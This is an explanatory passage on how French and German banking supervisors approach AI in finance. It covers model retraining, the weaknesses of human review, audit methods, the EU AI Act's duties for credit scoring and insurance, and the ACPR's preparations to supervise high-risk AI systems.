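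In 2018, Fliche and Yang asked when a bank whose internal model keeps learning must go back to its supervisor. Dupont and colleagues answered that machine learning needs no special rule. Traditional models also adjust their parameters to new data, some on a fixed schedule, so a bank's existing policy on model changes can cover both kinds. A bank should therefore report an update as soon as it judges the effect material, and should decide in advance how to judge this.

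This gives banks a workable test, but small changes can add up. If monthly retraining raises the average estimated probability of default by 0.05 percentage points each time, an estimate of 2% becomes 2.6% after a year, even though no single step may look material. A bank that compares each version only with the one before it would miss the change, so banks also need to compare each version with the last one they reported.

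Every firm should also have a fallback plan. If the AI can be separated from the rest of a process, the firm can go back to the old process while it repairs the fault. The consulting firm's clients could do this at any time by dropping the extra rules and keeping the regression. If a firm has rebuilt the process around AI, it needs a more elaborate substitute, which also requires validation.

Before outsourcing, a firm should analyse the risks, especially whether it could bring the work back in-house. A large bank may have all the necessary skills, but its departments may be too separate to rebuild what a supplier delivered as a single package. Dupont and colleagues advised against buying a finished model without the documented steps needed to reconstruct it. They also wanted the contract to guarantee both the firm and its supervisor access to the code and the model.

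### Why human review can fail

Several of these systems relied on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Fliche and Yang had already questioned this safeguard in the ACPR's 2018 discussion paper. They argued that an employee takes on more responsibility by contradicting an algorithm than by confirming its result. An employee who wrongly overrules the algorithm looks worse, especially to the people who check the work, than one who makes the same mistake as the algorithm and can use that as an excuse.

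Lending adds to this pressure. If a loan officer overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's decision is on file. If the officer wrongly confirms a refusal, no one finds out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan.

Fliche and Yang also thought that reviewers would spot obvious errors but would struggle to notice a slight bias repeated over thousands of cases. A reviewer may also invent a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how the model reached its result. The customer then receives a false explanation, and the firm takes longer to discover that the model is faulty.

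When the ACPR asked firms about these effects in its first consultation, most had hardly explored them and answered mainly about jobs. The ACPR conceded that its question had been unclear. Dupont and colleagues repeated the argument in 2020 and also recommended that staff should not define or word the algorithm's explanations, and that firms should write down when and how employees may intervene. If an employee overturns a score, these recommendations imply two separate records, one of what drove the score and one of why the employee disagreed.

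Later experiments support part of the argument. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Fliche and Yang expected this weakness when bias is hidden, although the equal rates of agreement do not show whether fear of blame was the cause. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

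People working with an algorithm can make better decisions when disagreement is part of the procedure. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending in which structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from corrections where the two conflicted, not from loosening standards overall. It may also be less risky for employees to disagree when the procedure calls for it.

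### A two-part audit

If reviewers of single cases tend to miss systematic faults, someone has to examine the model as a whole. Dupont and colleagues proposed that internal auditors and supervisors do this in two parts, by analysing the model's code, data and documents and by testing it as a black box.

The auditor starts from the explanation level that the firm has assigned to the algorithm. Levels 3 and 4 require the full analysis. For levels 1 and 2, the auditor first checks whether such a shallow explanation suits the risk, and then relies on outside tests. Without this first check, a firm could avoid the closer inspection by setting the level too low.

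Reading the code and data can expose a forbidden variable, an error in a formula or a training sample with too few young borrowers. It is less useful for predicting how a complex model will treat people unlike those in its data, and documents may describe the model the designers intended instead of the one they built. Outside tests, including explanatory methods such as SHAP, benchmark datasets and challenger models, can fill some of these gaps.

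A benchmark dataset can reveal only the faults that its test cases trigger. In the invented loan score from the 2020 method, a programmer typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 in the term that multiplies debt by missed payments. If no applicant in the benchmark has missed a payment, that term is always zero and the error stays hidden. An applicant with repayments at 40% of income and one missed payment would expose it, since the faulty model gives her 25 points and the correct one gives her 43, which is enough for the loan. But the auditor still needs independent evidence of the right answer, such as how similar borrowers have repaid.

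A challenger model is a second model that the auditor builds to compare with the firm's. One trained on repayment records might rate this applicant as an acceptable risk. The auditor would then know where the models disagree, and so where to look, though not which model was wrong. But if the bank has always refused people like her, its records contain no repayments by them, and the challenger has little to learn from. Two models trained on the same biased records may also agree because both have learned the same bias.

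Challenger models are also expensive. Dupont and colleagues noted that a bank's credit model typically takes dozens of employees several years to develop, even though it covers only that bank's data. At the time, ACPR inspectors examined a firm's existing model and did not try to build another.

To run these tests regularly, a supervisor would need data scientists, its own software and up-to-date test data from public sources, regulatory reports and past inspections. It would also have to adapt its tests to different output formats, because some of the transaction-monitoring models that the ACPR saw rated risk as low, medium or high, while others gave a numerical score. Requiring every firm to use the same model would solve this problem but make it more likely that all banks would misjudge a risk in the same way. Dupont and colleagues instead asked firms to make their systems modular and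 document them well.

### The Bundesbank's position

Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, published its own discussion paper five months later, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020), which cited the ACPR's. The bank's supervision department set out 12 considerations, including that "banking supervision is no algorithm supervision". It said supervisors should look at the risks that machine learning creates in a banking process, and would not always need a "deep dive" into the mathematics. The department rejected a general requirement for prior approval, which it thought would hinder innovation and create a massive administrative burden. The exception was internal models for regulatory capital, which already needed approval.

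The ACPR's staff too had not proposed general approval, and reserved the closest scrutiny for the riskiest uses. The two papers differ more on what the supervisor itself should be able to do. Dupont and colleagues wanted it to build benchmark datasets and challenger models, while the Deutsche Bundesbank put more weight on the bank's own validation and controls. The Bundesbank accepted black-box models as long as the risks remained under control, and considered tools such as SHAP helpful but limited.

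Their mandates explain part of the difference. The Bundesbank's supervisors considered ethical questions only indirectly, as a source of operational or business risk, and left customer and data protection to the authorities responsible for them. The ACPR's mandate includes customer protection, so it has a direct reason to examine why a model turned someone down.

The Bundesbank was more specific about human control. It insisted that people remain responsible for algorithmic decisions but did not want them to supervise each one, since they may not be able to understand the decisions. It preferred checks on samples chosen by risk and frequent oversight by developers. Sampling suits the first sanctions design, because people can judge any alert in the sample. It would help the second bank less, because the cases it missed were too rare to find with a sample of manageable size.

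The Bundesbank was also stricter about retraining, which it warned "can change everything overnight". It said banks should justify how often they retrain a model and show evidence of the benefit, whereas Dupont and colleagues had focused on whether each resulting change was large enough to report. In 2021 the Bundesbank and BaFin, the German financial regulator, followed up with a joint consultation on machine learning in the risk models of banks and insurers, according to the Bundesbank's *Machine learning methods* page.

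## Villeroy de Galhau's speeches to fintech firms and the ACPR's role under the EU AI Act

Villeroy de Galhau left questions of method to his staff and spoke about AI mostly in speeches to fintech firms, usually as one subject among several. At the Paris Fintech Forum on 30 January 2018, he announced the task force on AI. The ACPR explained in a note on the launch that algorithms can run repeatedly, for long periods and on a vast scale, so their effects could become systemic. In the market press, investingLive's *Bank of France governor Villeroy speaking at a fintech conference 30 Jan* reported only his call for the G20 to study cryptocurrencies.

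AI took up more of his speech of 14 October 2024, about a quarter of the text, which he gave to the Fintech Forum that the ACPR runs with the AMF. Villeroy de Galhau (2024), in *Forging a successful alliance between innovators and regulators*, admitted that nobody knew what AI would do to business models, but said that those who waited for certainty before innovating would "be sure to get it wrong". He announced that the ACPR "stands ready" to supervise AI in finance under the new EU AI Act. It had prepared through workshops, tech sprints and research, and had gained expertise in auditing algorithms, though he conceded that this would still take "a certain methodological leap". In return, he said, firms had to know and control the technology's dangers.

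A year later, at the forum of 9 October 2025, his theme was sovereignty, and he spoke mainly about equity finance and digital money. Two paragraphs discussed AI, one of them along with quantum computing. In *Fintechs et souveraineté*, Villeroy de Galhau (2025) promised that the ACPR would add as little as possible to firms' regulatory burden, concentrating on the largest risks and using its ordinary supervisory work wherever it could. He also warned that a few companies dominated specialised hardware, cloud services and foundation models, the large pretrained models that other firms adapt for their own use.

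In both forum speeches, Villeroy de Galhau also reported on the Fintech Charter, under which the ACPR commits to answering a firm's first enquiry within two weeks. It met that deadline in 92% of cases in 2024 and 98% in 2025. He did not, however, offer fintech firms lighter rules for AI.

By 21 May 2026, when Villeroy de Galhau presented the ACPR's annual report for the last time, AI had also become an external threat to firms. He devoted only a few sentences to this threat in *Broadening the horizon* (Villeroy de Galhau, 2026). He described a "quantum leap" in the performance of some generative models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5, and said AI was "turbocharging" cyber threats. He asked supervisors and firms for "responsiveness and responsibility". He also said technology was changing firms' relations with suppliers, who could no longer be regarded simply as service providers.

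Over these eight years, his advice to adopt new technology early hardly changed, but the risks he associated with AI did. In 2018 he spoke of helping French firms with the "controlled development" of AI, as if they would mostly build it themselves. By 2025 he was worried about the companies they bought it from, and by 2026 about attackers who were also using it. "Responsible innovation" is Beau's phrase, and Villeroy de Galhau did not define it in these speeches. His statements suggest that a firm should innovate without waiting for certainty, understand the risks, and answer for them even when the technology belongs to someone else. He did not say how well a firm must understand a model before using it, a question his staff had tried to answer with the four explanation levels.

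### What the AI Act requires of lenders and insurers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, turned part of this advice into law. In a November 2025 law journal article, *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025) explained that financial rules apply to institutions and how they are run, whereas the AI Act covers product safety in every industry. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while creating a European market for trustworthy AI.

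Two uses in banking and insurance count as high-risk. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, unless the system is used to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Among the systems firms brought to the ACPR's workshops, the household-equipment loan model is the clearest candidate. The business-loan model, the two systems for sanctions and money laundering, and the home insurance quote fall outside the category.

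The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reduce risks, document the system, check its conformity and register it | Assess its effect on people's fundamental rights |
| Data | Train it on relevant, representative data and look for bias | Enter relevant data, where the deployer controls the input |
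| Human control | Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent staff to oversee it |
| In operation | Monitor it and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Information | Give deployers instructions that include its limits | Tell people about its use and, on request, explain its role in a decision |

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys a finished system is normally only the deployer, but one that repurposes a general-purpose system for credit scoring becomes the provider.

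For these uses the provider checks conformity itself, so the ACPR may be the first independent body to examine a score, possibly after thousands of people have been refused loans. Beau seems to have had this weakness in mind when he wrote that compliance could not be a matter of internal certification and that institutions "cannot simply 'tick boxes'". He wanted the people who managed and monitored the algorithms to be competent and to understand in depth how they worked.

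The Act's right to an explanation also settles how much a lender must tell a refused borrower, which the 2020 paper left open. A person significantly affected by a high-risk system can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Telling the applicant that the bank uses a statistical score, which is level 1 on the ACPR's scale, would not be enough, and the lender would have to give an explanation close to level 2.

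### Overlapping rules

Banks and insurers already had rules on governance, internal control, outsourcing and computer security before the AI Act. Lawyers wanted to know which of these rules would satisfy the Act's new duties, and who would pay if an AI system failed. The ACPR and the AMF put such questions to the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place financière de Paris, a committee of legal experts for the Paris financial centre. Two partners of the law firm A&O Shearman led its working group of academics, lawyers and people from the industry, and one of them summarised the results in *AI* (Henry, 2025). The group examined how the Act interacts with sector rules, what governance firms need, and what new risks come from algorithms, data and dependence on technology. It also addressed the need to clarify liability when an AI system fails.

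The ACPR, the AMF, the Treasury and the Banque de France all had representatives in the group, so the report is not an industry attack on its supervisors. Its choice of topics suggests that the authorities shared some of the uncertainty.

Beau gave the fullest reply to the complaint about overlap at a conference in Lisbon on 27 October 2025. In *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*, Beau (2025) said that the European supervisory authorities had spent nearly a year comparing the two sets of rules and had found no major contradiction. He rejected a literal reading of the texts and proposed identifying what firms needed to report only once and supervisors needed to check only once.

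In risk management, for example, a bank already has arrangements for governance under EU banking law and for cyber risk under DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance. If these arrangements comply with those rules, Beau would treat them as meeting the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The bank would only have to add measures for new risks, such as discrimination or an algorithm too opaque to explain. The Act itself already allows some overlap of this kind. A financial institution that is a provider can largely satisfy the duty to have a quality management system by following its existing governance rules, but it must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

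For insurance, Beau similarly cited an opinion in which EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, found the AI Act's obligations almost equivalent to those in the sector's own rules. They differed in paperwork and in proportionality, since the sector's rules demand more of a firm as the risk rises.

This answers the objection about duplication better than the one about legal uncertainty. A supervisor's speech does not bind a court, and Beau said that the European Commission still had to issue guidelines on how the rules fit together. Equivalent procedures may also lead to different verdicts on the same model. For example, a variable that helps predict defaults may help protect a bank's capital but lower the scores of a legally protected group. Beau acknowledged that the two approaches could lead to different assessments of risk, but replied that the ACPR already had to balance solvency, customer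 protection and the fight against money laundering.

Both men relied on proportionality and shared checks to address cost, and neither gave an estimate. Villeroy de Galhau had conceded in 2024 that young firms faced significant costs from submitting similar reports to different authorities and from differing interpretations of the rules. He was talking about expansion into other European countries, but a fintech with one credit model and a small compliance team could have the same problem with the AI Act.

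### Why the ACPR, and from when

Market surveillance means checking products already in use and ordering corrections where they break the rules. For high-risk AI systems directly connected with financial services, the AI Act gives this job to the national authorities that already supervise the institutions, unless a member state makes other arrangements. Villeroy de Galhau called the choice of the ACPR "only natural" because almost all of France's neighbours intended to do the same and the work overlapped with the supervision of banks and insurers. An inspector who already knows how a bank approves its models can more easily examine a credit score.

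The arrangement is more complicated for the largest banks because the ECB supervises them directly. The Act requires national authorities to send the ECB any findings that may matter to its work. Beau's promise of no redundant checks depends on this information sharing.

In early December 2026 the ACPR was the government's choice and the natural candidate under the Act, but French law had not yet formally designated it. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. That autumn the government's draft plan named the ACPR as the authority for high-risk uses of AI in finance, which Villeroy de Galhau welcomed. On 3 December 2026, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not adopted an earlier bill adapting French law to EU law, and that the government had just introduced another. The new bill has 52 articles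 and covers the AI Act among many other subjects. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* dates it 25 November and records no vote.

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them because the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance were late. The French Sénat described hurried negotiations to agree the delay before that date. The institutions reached an agreement in May, which Wery (2026) analysed in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, and Regulation 2026/1744 put it into law. For credit scoring and for life and health insurance, the new date is 2 December 2027.

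Other parts of the Act did take effect on 2 August 2026, as the Ministère de l'Économie's *Règlement européen sur l’IA* announced. They include the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which affects banks' and insurers' chatbots.

A scoring system already in use when the high-risk rules take effect in 2027 will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. This revives the ACPR's old question about models that keep learning. A lender that retrains the same model on new data every month may argue that its design has not changed, even if many applicants now receive a different answer. Ordinary financial regulation still applies to such a model, and the ACPR under Moulin will decide how closely to examine it.

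### Preparing to inspect

Beau reported in Lisbon that, according to a recent ACPR survey, nearly all French banks and insurers now used AI systems, hoping to work more efficiently, serve customers better and manage risk. In 2018, Fliche and Yang had found uneven adoption. But a firm counts as a user in the new survey whether it has an email sorter or a credit model, so the result is a poor guide to how many high-risk systems the ACPR will have to supervise.

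Beau proposed that the ACPR monitor only the systems that posed significant risks. When necessary, its staff would carry out "under-the-hood" inspections, examining an algorithm's technical characteristics and discussing them with the firm. The method, still in development, was to assess governance, performance, robustness, fairness, explainability and cybersecurity. The four criteria of 2020 had not listed fairness or cybersecurity separately.

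Fairness may be the hardest to turn into a test. As Beau noted, lenders and insurers separate customers into groups as a normal part of their business. An inspector therefore cannot object to every difference in scores, and must decide which ones reflect risk and which are unjustified. Firms need to know in advance how the ACPR will decide this. The ACPR has held workshops on fairness and explainability with volunteer firms, hoping to develop the methods with them.

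Like the 2020 paper, Beau distinguished between audiences for explanations, but he asked for more than the paper's level 1 for staff who use a system every day. He wanted them to understand how the system works and what its limits are well enough to avoid both "systemic mistrust and blind trust".

Beau called recruiting specialists for this work "no small challenge" and expected the ACPR to need outside help. He thought this could come from research institutes, from a pool of technical experts that he said the state should set up for all market surveillance authorities, and perhaps from private compliance-technology firms. He also mentioned INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI security that France created in early 2025. Some private firms may also sell their services to the banks under inspection, so the ACPR would have to watch for conflicts of interest.

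A task force drawn from all the ACPR's departments has been preparing the legal, organisational and audit work, as well as cooperation in France and Europe. In October 2025 the authority created a directorate that combines its innovation teams with those supervising AI and cyber risk. Villeroy de Galhau presented this as a practical way to join innovation and regulation. The change puts technical staff in one place, but it also makes the same directorate responsible for welcoming new firms and inspecting their technology.

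The ACPR also uses AI in its own work to translate documents, transcribe telephone calls, analyse advertisements and carry out an initial review of regulatory reports. On-site inspectors use a system called LUCIA to analyse large volumes of bank transactions and judge whether a bank's anti-money-laundering models perform well. This is a step towards the independent testing that Dupont and colleagues wanted. It could help inspectors look beyond the alerts that a bank has chosen to review, but they would still need a way to confirm which of the other transactions were suspicious.

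In February 2024 the ACPR held another tech sprint, on large language models. Teams built prototypes that searched document collections, summarised reports, made preliminary compliance checks and drew charts from raw data. Beau called the results "particularly promising", though he gave no error rates. He added that the models needed rigorous oversight and that staff had to be able to trace results to their sources.

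### When the model belongs to someone else

Language models make it hard to follow the 2020 paper's advice to buy only models that a firm could reconstruct. A bank that uses a leading commercial language model through the cloud usually cannot see its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. This makes replication at level 4 impossible and limits the first half of the two-part audit to the bank's own software, its instructions to the model and whatever documents the supplier provides.

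How much this matters depends on what the model does. Suppose the lender in the invented loan example uses a language model only to read applicants' payslips, and keeps its own formula for the score. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, would owe €800 a month in repayments and has missed no payments. Repayments would take 40% of her income, so she scores 50 and gets the loan. If the language model misreads her income as €1,500, the share rises to 53% and her score falls to about 37, below the minimum of 40. The lender's explanation that her repayments are too high for her income would match the calculation but be wrong, because the calculation used the wrong income. An auditor can find this error by comparing the extracted incomes with a sample of payslips, without examining how the language model works.

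A lender that gives the whole file to the language model and asks whether to approve the loan is much harder to audit. The model can generate reasons, and the 2020 scale allowed for reasons that a model had learned to produce, but they may not reflect what determined the answer. The auditor can change one detail at a time, such as the applicant's district, and see whether the decision changes, repeating each test because the same file may produce different answers. Such tests can reveal a bias but cannot rule one out. The supplier may also replace the model, so the lender needs to record the version used, keep the inputs and outputs, and run the tests again after each update. The 2020 paper recommended archiving the old model itself, which this lender cannot do.

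Beau and Villeroy de Galhau mainly emphasized firms' responsibility, and neither proposed a special audit for these models. Villeroy de Galhau told firms, with cloud services in mind, that they remained responsible for their risks even where European authorities supervised a critical supplier under DORA. They had to keep control of the entire chain of subcontractors and audit their suppliers regularly. Several firms could share an audit, as German banks do.

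Sharing audits would help a small fintech that could not inspect a large cloud provider alone. A joint audit can examine the supplier's security, update procedures and plans for a breakdown, but it cannot establish whether the model treats a particular lender's applicants fairly, because that depends on the lender's instructions, data and customers. Each firm still has to run its own tests. If those leave too much doubt, the rule that the firm remains responsible implies that it should use the model for something less sensitive.

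The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build on them. It also gives supervisors some leverage that a single bank lacks. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the European Commission's AI Office to obtain that information. This may help the ACPR after a problem has come to light, but it does not give a bank the model's weights before launch.

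The European Banking Authority (EBA) has since warned that AI could expose banks to more cyberattacks and fraud and make them more dependent on outside companies, as MoneyVox reported on 19 November 2026 in *Les risques de cyberattaques et de fraudes accrus par l'IA*. Because many banks rely on the same infrastructure, a disruption at one large supplier could spread to all of them. Auditing that supplier jointly may make a failure less likely, but if it happened, the banks would still fail together.

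The warning came nearly three weeks after attackers stole more than €100 million from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa in an unusually sophisticated cyberattack. MoneyVox did not report that the attackers had used AI. The EBA still considered European banks resilient, and noted that they were already using AI, including the most advanced models, to find weaknesses in their own systems. It said the benefits depended on good governance and adequate human oversight.
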